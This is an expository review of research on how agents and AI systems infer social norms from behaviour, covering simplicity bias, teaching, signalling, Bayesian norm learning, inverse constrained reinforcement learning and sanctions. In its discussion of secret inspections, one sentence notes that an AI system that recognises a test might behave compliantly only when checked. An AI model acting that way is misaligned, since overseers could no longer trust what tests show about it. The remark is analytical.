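The bounds based on description length showed that a newcomer who prefers short rules usually needs fewer observations. Those bounds take the norm as given. In *Machine-Learning to Trust* (Spiegler, 2025), the learners are learning one another's behaviour, and their preference for simplicity can destroy the pattern they are trying to learn.

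Suppose skippers land one after another. Each decides whether to help haul the previous skipper's boat, and hopes the next one will help with hers. Getting help raises a skipper's payoff by 1, and giving it lowers her payoff by 0.6. The next skipper knows only whether she helped. She should always help if doing so raises her own chance of getting help by more than 0.6, and never help if it raises that chance by less. In either case she would ignore what the previous skipper did, and so would everyone else, which leaves no reward for helping. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only if the difference is exactly 0.6. If complexity carries no penalty, a difference of exactly 0.6 can sustain full cooperation. For example, if skippers always help those who helped and help those who refused 40% of the time, nobody refuses and the threat of less help is never carried out.

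Spiegler's learners sort situations into groups and predict the average behaviour in each group. They choose the grouping that minimises their mean squared prediction error plus a penalty c for each group. Merging "she helped" with "she refused" raises a learner's error by p(1 − p) × 0.6², where p is the share of skippers who help. When almost everyone helps, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so she merges the two. She then expects the same treatment whatever she does, and stops helping.

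If c = 0.05, the two groups stay separate only when p is at most 5/6, so at most 83% of skippers can help. If c is above 0.09, cooperation is impossible. Cooperation is harder to sustain when helping requires a smaller sacrifice. If that sacrifice is 0.4, the difference in treatment is also only 0.4, which is easier to overlook, and cooperation is impossible once c exceeds 0.04.

Cooperation also falls when circumstances vary. Suppose the cost of helping is drawn once, before the first skipper lands, from several equally likely levels, and everyone knows the result. Learners who must predict behaviour at every level have to keep more groups apart, and each group covers fewer cases. Under a slightly stricter definition of equilibrium, Spiegler proves that cooperation can survive at m cost levels only if 2cm³ is at most 1. With c = 0.05, that means at most two levels, even if twenty are possible.

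The exact figures depend on cooperation that is fragile because each skipper must be perfectly indifferent between helping and refusing. Spiegler acknowledges that learners with a finite sample would almost never be indifferent, although limited data is the usual reason for penalising complexity. But the mechanism seems likely to matter more widely, because a sanction that works well is rarely used, and a learner who ignores rare events to keep her rule simple will ignore the sanction too.

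### Demonstrators who choose their examples

A villager who wants the newcomer to learn can pick the most informative examples. The teaching dimension, which Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, measures how few examples can be enough. For a single rule, it is the smallest number of labelled situations that rules out every other candidate in the hypothesis class. For the whole class, it is the number needed for the rule that is hardest to teach.

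If the newcomer considers only Rules A, B and C, one situation is enough to teach any of them. For example, only Rule A forbids an elder from fishing when the stock is low and the other two facts are false. If she considers all 65,536 rules, even a perfect teacher has to show her all sixteen situations, whichever rule is true.

Between these extremes, the form of the rule matters. Suppose the newcomer knows that the norm is an and-rule. A villager can then teach her Rule A with three examples, however many facts there are: fishing is forbidden when only "low" holds, forbidden when all the facts hold, and permitted when none do. Across the two forbidden cases, every fact except "low" is true once and false once, so no other fact can be a condition. The permitted case rules out a ban on all fishing.

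She needs four examples to identify Rule C if she knows that the norm is a parity rule, because there are sixteen parity rules over four facts and a correct example rules out at most half of the remaining candidates. With a hundred facts, she needs a hundred examples. The table compares these numbers with the average number of random examples she would need to identify the rule if each fact is true half the time.

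| Rule and hypothesis class | Facts | Chosen examples | Random examples, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A among and-rules | 4 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Rule A among and-rules | 100 | 3 | 18 |
| Rule C among parity rules | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| A parity rule over all the facts | 100 | 100 | 102 |

A teacher therefore greatly reduces the number of examples the newcomer needs for Rule A, but hardly reduces it for a long parity rule. For a parity rule, the teacher can reduce the newcomer's computation instead. Learning parity from random examples appears infeasible when some labels are wrong, but a teacher can show each fact on its own several times. The newcomer then takes the most common label for each fact and adds the fact to her list if that label is "forbidden".

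These figures assume that somebody labels the forbidden cases. A villager who teaches by fishing can show only what is permitted, but the newcomer can learn more from his trips if she knows he is trying to teach her. Suppose she thinks Rules A and B are equally likely, and he can arrange one trip in any permitted situation. Rule A permits eight situations and Rule B twelve, so if he chose at random, a trip at a healthy stock would favour Rule A by 12/8, or 1.5 to 1. If he is teaching, the same trip is stronger evidence for Rule A, because to convey Rule B he would probably have sent an elder out at low stock, which Rule A forbids.

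Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths proposed a model of this reasoning in which the teacher chooses each example with probability proportional to how strongly the learner would then believe the true rule. If the newcomer allows for this, the same trip favours Rule A by 2.25 to 1. If the teacher expects this, he has even less reason to choose a healthy-stock trip under Rule B, and the odds rise to 2.625 to 1. If each keeps allowing for the other's reasoning, the odds approach 3 to 1. But if he was just going fishing and not teaching her, the correct odds are still 1.5 to 1, and she will be too confident.

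### Agents who gain from being misread

Some villagers want the observer to reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose an inspector announces that he will grant a licence to fish unsupervised to anyone he doesn't see fishing on the next four low-stock mornings. A sincere fisher follows Rule A and stays ashore. A pretender follows no norm, gains 2 from each trip and values the licence at 10. If the inspector stands on the quay every morning, the pretender gives up 8 over the four mornings to get 10, so he stays ashore too. Economists call this pooling, because agents of different types act alike.

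The inspector learns nothing from the four quiet mornings, because both men would behave the same way. If he overlooked the pretender's motive and used the earlier figures for a noisy chooser with a gain of 2, he would think the mornings favoured the norm by about 3,000 to 1. Even if only one in ten fishers without the norm would pretend, no number of quiet mornings can favour the norm by more than 10 to 1.

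A longer probation would help by making it unprofitable to pretend, rather than by supplying more data. The pretender would lose 12 by staying ashore for six mornings, which is more than the licence is worth to him, so he would go fishing and reveal that he is pretending. If he valued the licence at 100, the probation would have to last 51 mornings. Michael Spence's model of signalling uses the same logic: a signal is informative if some people lose more by sending it than others.

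The inspector can also learn more by watching less, if he watches secretly. Suppose he keeps to four mornings but watches each with probability 0.3, and the fishers find out only at the end whether he saw them. A pretender who fishes every morning gains 8 and still has a 24% chance of the licence, worth 2.4 on average. The total of 10.4 exceeds the 10 he gets by staying ashore, so he fishes, and the inspector catches him 76% of the time. If the inspector watches with probability 0.4 instead, fishing is worth only 9.3. The pretender then stays ashore, which protects the fish, but the inspector again learns nothing. The inspector therefore has to choose between protecting the fish and exposing the pretender.

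These results depend on what each side knows. The inspector has to know roughly what a trip and the licence are worth to the pretender, or he may choose a probation that is too short or a watch that is too strict. Secret checks fail if the pretender can tell when they are happening, because he will stay ashore on those mornings and fish on the others. An AI system that recognises a test might do the same.

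A pretender also has to know the norm well enough to imitate someone who follows it. He is more likely to make mistakes under Rule C, which takes more checking, than under Rule A. But a sincere newcomer still learning Rule C will make similar mistakes, and the inspector may think she is pretending.

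## Algorithms that infer norms from behaviour

Most algorithms that learn norms don't account for agents who pretend. Their designers assume that the observed agents mostly follow the norm and don't care what the observer concludes. Even when both assumptions hold, the algorithms often infer rules that nobody follows.

Several of these algorithms use an idea that Tan and Ong tested on people. Because a norm binds everyone, an observer can pool evidence about it from agents with different desires. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built a complete system on this idea in 2024. Their simulated agents infer norms by watching each other and act on what they infer, which gives the other agents more evidence.

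### A game with norms added

A Markov game runs through a series of states. At each step every agent chooses an action, and the actions together determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's norm-augmented Markov game adds two things. Each agent has beliefs about which norms everyone follows almost all the time, and an agent that breaks a norm it believes in pays an internal cost, much like guilt. The agent subtracts the expected cost from its ordinary reward R:

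R′ = R − Σ P(ν) × C(ν) × ν(h)

Here P(ν) is the agent's belief in the norm ν, C(ν) is the agent's loss from violating it, and ν(h) is 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. Suppose a fisher thinks Rule A is 60% likely to be the norm and would lose 4 by breaking it. His expected loss from a low-stock trip is then 2.4, which is more than the gain of 2, so he stays ashore even though he is far from sure of the norm. Anyone who sees this becomes a little surer that Rule A is the norm.

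Norms can sustain themselves this way. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan describe a normative equilibrium, in which agents hold the same beliefs about the norms and nearly always comply with those they believe in. They note that once agents believe in a set of norms firmly enough, a high enough violation cost will keep the set stable. A norm's stability in this model is therefore not evidence that the norm is beneficial.

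The agents live in a world adapted from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent games. They eat apples, which are worth 1 each, and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirty. Agents can clean the river and pay each other in apples. Markings on the ground show who owns each territory, and an agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

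### Rules and plans

A prohibition in this system consists of a type of action and a result the action must not have. For example, an agent must not move to a square that holds an apple and belongs to somebody else. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. The village's rule about returning borrowed nets has the same form.

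The list of candidate norms allows up to three conditions joined by "and". Rules A and B would fit this format. Rule C needs all four facts in every clause, so a learner with this limit could not represent it, however much behaviour it observed.

An agent that knows the norms plans in two ways. Normally it looks for the most rewarding actions, taking into account the penalty for breaking prohibitions. When something triggers an obligation, it stops pursuing rewards and looks for the most efficient way to fulfil the obligation without doing anything forbidden. If it has several obligations, it deals with them in the order they arose. Planning this way keeps the computation manageable, but the agent does not anticipate obligations it has yet to incur. For example, a fisher who planned this way would borrow a net without considering that he would have to mend it.

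An agent that is unsure of the norms can follow every norm it considers at least 95% likely. Alternatively, it can sample norms with probabilities that match its beliefs, follow them for 10 or 15 steps, and then sample again. The second method leads it to try norms it is less sure of.

### Updating beliefs about 68 norms

The learner revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For a set of norms N,

P(N | actions) ∝ P(actions | N) × P(N).

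The learner estimates how likely the observed actions would be under N by running the planner for each agent it sees. It assumes that every agent knows the norms for certain and that their choices are noisily rational, with β = 1.

The 68 candidate norms make 2⁶⁸ possible sets, or about 3 × 10²⁰, which is far too many to compare. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore use a mean-field approximation, which updates the belief in each norm separately, as if no other norm were in force. The learner then tracks only 68 beliefs.

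Each norm starts with a probability of 5%, or odds of 19 to 1 against. To reach 95%, or 19 to 1 in favour, it needs evidence of 19 × 19 = 361 to 1. If an agent can only take or leave an apple worth 1, and taking it would bring guilt of 1, then leaving it is evidence of about 1.9 to 1 for the norm, so ten such acts are enough to reach 95%.

### What the learner got right and wrong

In the first experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. The experienced agents followed zero to five norms, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran each condition 13 times. They counted a norm as learned if the learner's belief in it reached 95%. Recall is the share of active norms that the learner learned, and precision is the share of learned norms that were active. The last column is a rough estimate of the number of false norms, because it is calculated from average recall and precision.

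| Active norms | Precision after 300 steps | Recall after 300 steps | False norms acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.57 | about 9 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.82 | about 12 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.83 | about 11 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.83 | about 12 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.83 | about 9 |

The learner found most of the active norms, but it also acquired about ten false ones whatever the others were doing. Precision rises down the table mainly because there were more true norms to find, not because it got better at rejecting false ones. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast the learner's 300 steps with the millions that an earlier method needed to learn norms by trial and error, although their learner does more computation at each step.

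Precision fell when the learner watched for longer. With five active norms, it was 0.47 after 75 steps and 0.32 after 300. These averages imply that the learner added about three true norms and seven false ones in the last 225 steps.

Many of the false norms overlapped with true ones. If a cleaner must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty, he must also clean it when it is more than 40% dirty, and the list contained seven such thresholds for cleaners. A learner that considered the norms together would need only the 30% norm to explain the cleaning. The mean-field approximation prevents this, because it counts each act of cleaning in full as evidence for every norm the act fits. These errors are fairly harmless, since a cleaner who believes all seven norms behaves just like one who believes only the one with the lowest threshold.

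Other false norms came from states that the agents avoided for another reason. The learner sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because regular cleaning kept it from getting that dirty. This error could be harmful, because if the cleaners fell behind, an agent that believed the rule would stand still when the river most needed cleaning. The precision figures don't distinguish such errors from harmless ones.

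The learner also missed a real norm. Farmers had an obligation to pay their cleaner, but they had to chase the cleaner to do it, which was hard. After 300 steps, the learner's average belief in the obligation was only 0.4. When a farmer failed to catch the cleaner, the learner often treated the missed payment as evidence that there was no obligation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that better learners should distinguish unintentional failure from the absence of a norm. A learner could do that by checking whether the farmer tried to pay.

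In a separate comparison, the agents earned more in total with all five norms active than with none, and far fewer apple fields dried up. The cleaning obligations seemed to help most. A ban on taking apples from sparse areas had little effect, perhaps because the agents had to forgo eating the apples it saved.

### Losing norms and inventing them

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether norms outlive the agents who follow them. They started with six agents, two in each role, and three of the six knew the norms. Agents had limited lifespans, and each one that died was replaced by a newborn that knew none of the norms. A prohibition on taking too many apples passed from generation to generation even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations were often lost even when agents lived for 600 steps, although a learner in the first experiment had picked up most of them in 300 steps.

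One reason is that a newborn could learn the prohibition from all five other agents, but a young cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch. Every ten steps, the agents also drew a new set of norms to follow, and they abandoned an unfinished obligation if they didn't draw it again. If cleaning the river takes 20 steps, a cleaner who gives the obligation a probability of one half has to draw it twice in a row, so he finishes only a quarter of the time. The next cleaner sees little cleaning, gives the obligation an even lower probability, and cleans even less often.

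In another experiment, three agents started with no norms to learn. They still converged on shared norms, because each tried out rules it half believed in, and the others took this as evidence that the rules existed. Many of these norms were useless, such as a rule against moving while facing east. Since the agents were penalised for breaking any norm they believed in, they had no reason to drop the useless ones. A newcomer who wrongly infers that a rule exists, and follows it, can therefore make the inference true by giving others a reason to follow the rule too.

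Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of all these experiments to study how agents learn the content of norms. They point out that designers can often build in a motive to comply.

### Counting what agents avoid

An earlier method, described in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2013), infers norms from the plans agents choose. It is meant to work where people rarely break norms and so rarely punish each other. The learner needs records of behaviour and a plan library, which lists the ways of achieving each goal. It works out an agent's goal from its actions, then lists every other plan that would have achieved the same goal from the same starting point.

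Suppose a skipper can reach the northern fishing grounds through a strait or around an island, and always goes around. The program marks going around the island as possibly obligatory on that trip, and going through the strait as possibly forbidden. If anyone then goes through the strait, the program drops both conclusions, because its basic version assumes that nobody ever breaks a norm.

The extended version tolerates some violations. For every possible norm, it counts the evidence for and against, and it accepts the norm if the ratio of for to against exceeds a threshold. If skippers avoided the strait 30 times and used it 4 times, the ratio would be 7.5, so a program with a threshold of 5 would accept the prohibition. The extended version also accepts any prohibition with no observed violations, even if nobody has had the chance to break it.

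The method can express an obligation or prohibition on a task or state within a larger task, such as "never pass through London when travelling". It cannot express the obligations that follow a violation, such as paying compensation. The counts also don't measure how much an agent gives up by complying. If a strong current makes the strait slow, skippers will avoid it whether or not there is a norm. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that the method infers false norms in such cases. The only test they report is unpublished and used a simpler version of the method. That version found the right norms in a simulated road network when everyone complied, but it inferred many false obligations when it had data on only a few trips.

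### Weighing compliance against violation

In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) replaced the counts with probabilities. They objected that the extended counting method needs too much memory. A library of 1,000 tasks produces about a million task-context pairs, and each pair needs counts for a possible obligation and a possible prohibition.

One algorithm infers norms from how agents move between places on a map, comparing each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms. It assumes that an agent first decides whether to comply and then picks a plan at random, with some plans more likely than others. An observer who knows which plans are more likely can therefore allow for this when inferring norms.

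For example, suppose there are ten equally attractive routes, four of them pass through the strait, and skippers comply with any norm 90% of the time. Without a norm, each route has probability 0.1. If the norm forbids the strait, each permitted route has probability 0.9/6 + 0.1/10 = 0.16, and each forbidden route has probability 0.01. Judged by the route alone, a trip that avoids the strait favours the norm by 1.6 to 1, and a trip through it counts against the norm by 10 to 1, so it takes five compliant trips to outweigh one violation.

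A second calculation includes visible sanctions. Suppose half of all violations draw a rebuke, and skippers are rebuked for private reasons on one trip in a hundred. A rebuke after a trip through the strait then favours the norm by about 50 to 1, which outweighs the violation as evidence against it. Cranefield and colleagues report that the combined method needed fewer observations than existing ones.

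It can express six types of norm. Three require an agent to visit a place at some point, to go straight to one place after reaching another, or to visit one place eventually after reaching another. The other three forbid these actions. The learner considers only one norm at a time so, like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's, it cannot recognise when one norm makes another redundant. Some norms are also indistinguishable on a particular map. If two roads lead out of a village towards the same destination, forbidding one has the same effect as requiring the other.

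The 2016 method needed a complete list of candidate norms in advance. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) removed this restriction by generating candidates from a grammar, which can produce infinitely many. The program starts with a random norm and replaces part of it with a new random piece. It decides whether to keep the change by comparing how probable the two versions are and how well they explain the behaviour. It repeats these steps many times, and the norms it visits most often are the most probable ones.

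This favours shorter norms, because every extra piece of a norm requires another random choice in the grammar and so lowers the norm's initial probability, much as a longer description did in the newcomer's calculations. The grammar can also express rules with exceptions, like Rule B, by letting a permission override an obligation or prohibition. In a simulation where a robot arm moved coloured blocks between zones, the program identified the true norm. But it had to be given the rate at which the robot departed from the norm, and it could combine at most two norms, one of them a permission.

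### Learning constraints from experts

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the unknown limits on experts' behaviour from a known reward and records of how the experts pursue it. The program computes the most rewarding way to act and compares this with what the experts do. If its plan includes a profitable act that the experts avoid, it penalises that act and plans again, until its behaviour matches theirs. For example, a program given the prices of fish and fuel might at first plan to fish when stocks are low. If the villagers never do so, it would infer that something forbids it.

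This avoids much of the ambiguity between desires and norms, but only if the program is given the correct desires in advance. If its designer left out the cost of fuel, the program would wrongly infer a prohibition from ordinary thrift.

Researchers have gradually widened the range of limits that such programs can learn. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) moved from strict bans to limits that the experts respect on average. In the village, such a limit might allow low-stock trips as long as each fisher averaged no more than two a season. Limits can also depend on context. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of merging onto a motorway, where the distance a driver should keep depends on speed, traffic and weather. According to *ILCL* (2025), earlier methods usually looked for constraints that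 always apply, while many tasks involve an order of events, such as waiting until a light turns green. *ILCL* learns constraints expressed in temporal logic and reports better results than existing methods on four tasks.

### Rules a person can read

Many of these methods learn a constraint as a score for each combination of state and action. A person cannot easily check these scores, and they may be useless on a different map. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) instead learned a short logic program for a puzzle and a traffic simulation. In *Symplex*, Deane and Ray (2025) objected that existing methods of this kind worked only on a small scale and could learn only strict constraints, which the learner could not revise when experts later behaved differently.

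Their system combines a neural network, which looks for the most rewarding actions, with a rule-learning program. When the network favours an action that the experts never take, the system treats this action as forbidden, and the program tries to find a general rule that covers it. For example, the program might replace a list of forbidden squares with the rule that a car must stay on the road. The system then penalises the network for breaking the rule and repeats the process. In a simulated town, the system learned to stay on the road and to enter a junction only on green.

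Deane and Ray then added a larger map with a pothole, along with records of experts driving around the pothole. A car with a strict rule against leaving the road would be stuck at the pothole. Their system gives newer rules larger penalties, so it learned to leave the road and incur the smaller penalty.

The car behaves correctly, but the system treats leaving the road as the lesser of two violations instead of learning an exception. By contrast, an elder who fishes at low stock does nothing wrong under Rule B. Deane and Ray suggest that a person could guide the program towards a rule with the exception built in. Setting penalties by the order in which rules are learned also seems fragile, because a learner might meet the exception before the general rule.

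The 2025 extended abstract describes only this case study, which covers two traffic norms, and gives no error rates. A fuller paper from the same year, *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the approach learned strict constraints more efficiently and accurately than existing methods, again in simulated traffic.

### Treating everything unseen as forbidden

The learner in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) makes something close to the cautious guess that a newcomer can make when she sees only compliance. If it has seen only one action in a given state, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted. It treats any action it has not seen in that state as forbidden.

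They tested this in a simulated supermarket, first on the task of fetching a basket. The demonstrator was a program they had trained with penalties for breaking the shop's norms. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner had found a single "obligatory" action in 278 of the 349 positions where it had to act. With so few choices left, it completed the task almost every time from the start of training. An ordinary learner took about 1,500 attempts to complete it reliably.

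The learner commits no violations because it only does what it has seen compliant agents do, but it has hardly identified the norms. The simulation monitors twelve norms, including rules against shoplifting, blocking the exit and standing too close to other shoppers, while most of the obligations the learner infers are to take the next step on an efficient route. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may just be the best one. This is over-imitation, which means copying behaviour that the norm does not require. A learner that used these obligations to judge other shoppers would treat anyone who took a different aisle as violating a norm.

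A second procedure infers more general obligations by comparing what changes between the places all the demonstrators visit. It inferred from two shopping trips with different lists that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Only the duty to pay corresponds to one of the twelve norms. The others are steps in shopping itself, which the procedure cannot distinguish from norms using only two successful trips.

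The basic method also depends on the shop's layout and on actions always having their intended effect. If another shopper bumped the learner into a position that no demonstrator had visited, the learner would have no permitted action.

### Coordination at full speed

All these systems learn rules about particular acts. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for something looser than such rules, in encounters that last about six seconds. Their 96 participants played 3,456 rounds of a game in which one player controls a pedestrian, the other controls a car, and both want to cross a junction first. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by changing speed. The first to cross gains 50. A collision leaves the driver with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

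By comparing good rounds with bad ones, Yang and colleagues arrived at three principles:

- Outcome predictability: the players' movements should make it clear early on who will go first. Yang and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty as the entropy of a neural network's predictions.
- Value alignment: one player should press ahead while the other gives way. They express the weight each player gives to the other's progress as an angle from 0° to 90°, and the two angles should add up to about 90°.
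- Advantage awareness: the player who starts closer or faster should usually go first. When neither has this advantage, the car tends to go first.

They then described these principles in instructions to a language model. Such models respond too slowly to play live, so Yang and colleagues trained small, fast programs to imitate the model's decisions under different instructions. Teams of one person and the program based on the three principles scored nearly four times as high as teams of one person and the program based only on a description of the game, and 43% higher than teams of two people.

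Much of the program's improvement over pairs of people did not require the three principles. Another version, instructed to put avoiding collisions ahead of going first, came within 12% of the best score and, by the same figures, beat pairs of people by about 28%. The principles still helped the program stay assertive, and people who played against the version with them scored higher than those who played against any other version.

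Yang and colleagues also trained programs to imitate the human players directly. None matched the program based on the principles. The one trained only on the best rounds did worse than those also trained on poor ones, probably because its data included no recoveries from a bad start. Their conclusion that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination is too strong, because the imitators were small programs trained on only these 3,456 rounds, while the other program also drew on a language model's existing knowledge.

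The principles are also closer to conventions than to norms. If the other player is going to cross first, racing him risks a heavy loss, so giving way is in a player's own interest. The principles measure how well a whole encounter goes and do not mark any single act as forbidden. The researchers worked them out from the data, so a program placed in an unfamiliar community would still need a way to find principles of its own.

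## How punishment affects what newcomers learn

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated agents learned norms without seeing any sanctions, but newcomers in most communities see some. A sanction can show that an act is forbidden and give people a motive to comply, but it doesn't always do both. A fisher who already knows the norm learns nothing new from a fine, though he may stay ashore to avoid another. An onlooker can learn from the same fine that the act is forbidden, without having to pay it.

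Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn from labels of this kind. Agents can zap each other with a beam, and all of them learn of every zap. Each agent trains a classifier on these events to predict whether the group would disapprove of what another agent has been doing. Each agent also has a separate built-in motive to punish in line with the group, which gives the others a reason to comply. In two simulated problems where agents could free-ride on each other's work, the groups developed shared norms and earned more. Chance partly determined which norm a group developed, because the agents copied and amplified patterns that first arose by accident.

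In the classifier's training data, choosing not to zap another agent when it was possible counts as approval. This can mislead a learner if enforcement is inconsistent. Suppose neighbours punish 30% of low-stock trips and 1% of other trips. A newcomer who judges by whether most low-stock trips go unpunished will conclude that they are permitted. She will do better if she compares the two rates.

### Late, mistaken and unexplained sanctions

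Delay makes it harder for a newcomer to tell what a sanction was for. If the villagers wait until Sunday to show their disapproval, and the newcomer has made six trips since the previous Sunday, any of them could be the reason.

Punishing innocent people weakens the incentive to follow a norm and teaches newcomers less about it. Suppose a village has a norm against fishing when stocks are low. A fisher gains 2 by breaking it and loses 5 if he is shunned, and the village shuns half of those who break it. If it also shuns 1% of those who comply, breaking the norm adds (0.5 − 0.01) × 5 = 2.45 to his expected loss, so he stays ashore. If it shuns 20% of those who comply, breaking the norm adds only 1.5, so he goes out. A newcomer who sees someone shunned also has weaker evidence that that person broke a norm, because norm-breakers are now only 2.5 times as likely to be shunned as people who comply,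 down from 50 times.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, point out that people often respond to a violation with silence, avoidance or exclusion, without showing which rule was broken. Suppose a newcomer to a village has twenty habits that the villagers don't share, and exactly one is forbidden. A villager could tell her which one. Otherwise, she can find it within five days if each day she keeps about half of the habits still in doubt and drops the others, as long as the villagers react to every violation. If they overlook some, a day without a reaction no longer proves that the habits she kept are allowed.

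An explanation can also make punishment more effective. *Punish and Voice* (2013) compared punishment, messages and the two together in a game where players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot. Punishment increased cooperation when players combined it with a message about the norm.

Even a prompt and accurate sanction doesn't show that a norm is worth having. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, changed the game so that every contribution lowered both the contributor's payoff and the group's. People contributed more when they could punish each other, so punishment left the group worse off.

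### Why a group might benefit from silly rules

Some enforced norms have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call them silly rules, but stress that the people who follow them may take them very seriously. Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers and keep their arrows warm in smoke, although a cold arrow presumably works too. An AI system learning to make arrows by watching them might leave these steps out. But the Awá mock the one man who makes unusually long arrows with bright feathers, which suggests that the steps are norms.

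Following and enforcing silly rules takes effort, so it is puzzling that groups have so many. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that these rules help members find out whether their group enforces its rules. Suppose the village requires fishers to board their boats left foot first. Boarding right foot first harms nobody, but everyone boards in full view every day, so a newcomer soon learns how many neighbours care about rules. Without the boarding rule, she might not find out until someone committed a serious offence, such as stealing her net.

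In this model, members know all the rules but don't know how many of the others are punishers, who respond to every violation. Each interaction involves an outsider who may break a rule and two members, one the potential victim and the other a bystander. The outsider complies only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider complies and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, she neither gains nor loses. Punishers lose a small amount in each interaction by signalling that they would punish. Before any interaction, a member can leave the group for good and get 0 from then on.

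Ignoring the cost of signalling, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Members estimate this share from the people they have met. Silly interactions take place in addition to important ones, so if 90% of interactions are silly, a member meets ten bystanders for every important interaction, instead of the one she would meet without silly rules.

If signalling is free, members always do better with more silly rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that as the share of silly interactions approaches 100%, a member loses almost nothing by not knowing the number of punishers in advance. Their proof considers a member who watches for a while and then decides once and for all whether to stay. She can find out how many punishers there are before risking much, because few of the interactions she watches are important. If 99% of interactions are silly, she can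 expect 0.1 important ones in the first ten, and if 99.99% are silly, only 0.01 in the first hundred.

They then varied the cost of signalling and simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. The table gives a member's starting belief as the numbers of punishers and non-punishers she acts as if she had already met.

| Situation | Punishers | Starting belief | Effect of many silly rules |
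|---|---|---|---|
| Members are confident | 60% | 30 to 20 | more groups collapse if signalling is costly |
| Members lose confidence for no good reason | 60% | 1.2 to 0.8 | more groups survive if signalling is cheap |
| Members lose confidence and punishers really are scarce | 40% | 1.2 to 0.8 | groups collapse sooner if signalling is cheap |

Both starting beliefs put the share of punishers at 60%, but the weaker one changes much more easily. After meeting one non-punisher, a confident member lowers her estimate to 59%, while a member who has lost confidence lowers hers to 40% and may leave a group that was worth staying in. Silly rules give her more chances to correct her estimate. When signalling was only a small burden and 90% of interactions were silly, about three quarters of the groups that had lost confidence for no good reason lasted 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. A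 time step is long enough for about one important interaction per member. Groups with fewer silly rules were less likely to last, and the ones that survived had lost most of their members.

When only 40% of members were punishers, most groups with many silly rules collapsed within a few time steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as a benefit, because members of such a group lose more than they gain and do better to leave early.

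However, groups with many silly rules last only if punishers lose very little by signalling. When signalling took 0.02 from a punisher's payoff per interaction, these groups collapsed quickly even when members were confident. If 95% of interactions are silly, a punisher signals about twenty times for every important interaction and so loses 0.4. A victim gains only 0.2 on average from an important interaction when 60% of bystanders are punishers.

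The argument also assumes that the same people enforce every rule. If neighbours object when someone boards with the wrong foot but ignore fishing when stocks are low, a newcomer who sees them enforce the boarding rule will be too confident that they also enforce Rule A. The model's members know the rules from the start, so it doesn't show that silly rules help anyone learn what the rules are. A newcomer who doesn't know the rules has to learn the silly ones as well.

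The newcomer will eventually also want to know which rules are silly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a learner who treats all enforced rules as equally important will manage well until following them all becomes too burdensome. In a storm, for example, a fisher should ignore the left-foot boarding rule and help his neighbour. They also expect silly rules to vary more between communities, because important rules usually differ only for a reason. Someone moving to another village should therefore be less confident of finding the boarding rule there than a rule against theft.

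### An experiment with poisonous berries

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied agents that start without knowing what is forbidden or how to punish. The agents use reinforcement learning, acting at random at first and gradually favouring actions that earn more reward. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, move around a small two-dimensional world and eat berries worth 4 points each. Berries are plentiful, so the agents hardly compete for food.

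Berries of one colour are poisonous. An agent that eats one notices nothing for 100 steps, after which every berry it eats is worth only 1 point. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one did the harm. Köster and colleagues trained separate populations under three conditions:

- No berry is taboo.
- The poisonous berry is taboo.
- The poisonous berry and one harmless berry are both taboo.

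Eating a taboo berry marks an agent with a change of colour that only the other agents can see. Any agent can fire a punishing beam at another. An agent earns a reward for punishing a marked agent, and the mark then disappears.

| Target of the beam | Punisher | Punished agent | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry when it was taboo, because punishment usually came much sooner than the poison took effect. Without a taboo, they never learned to avoid it, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall. After the early stage of learning, groups with a taboo earned more in total than groups without one, even though every punishment lowered the group's total reward.

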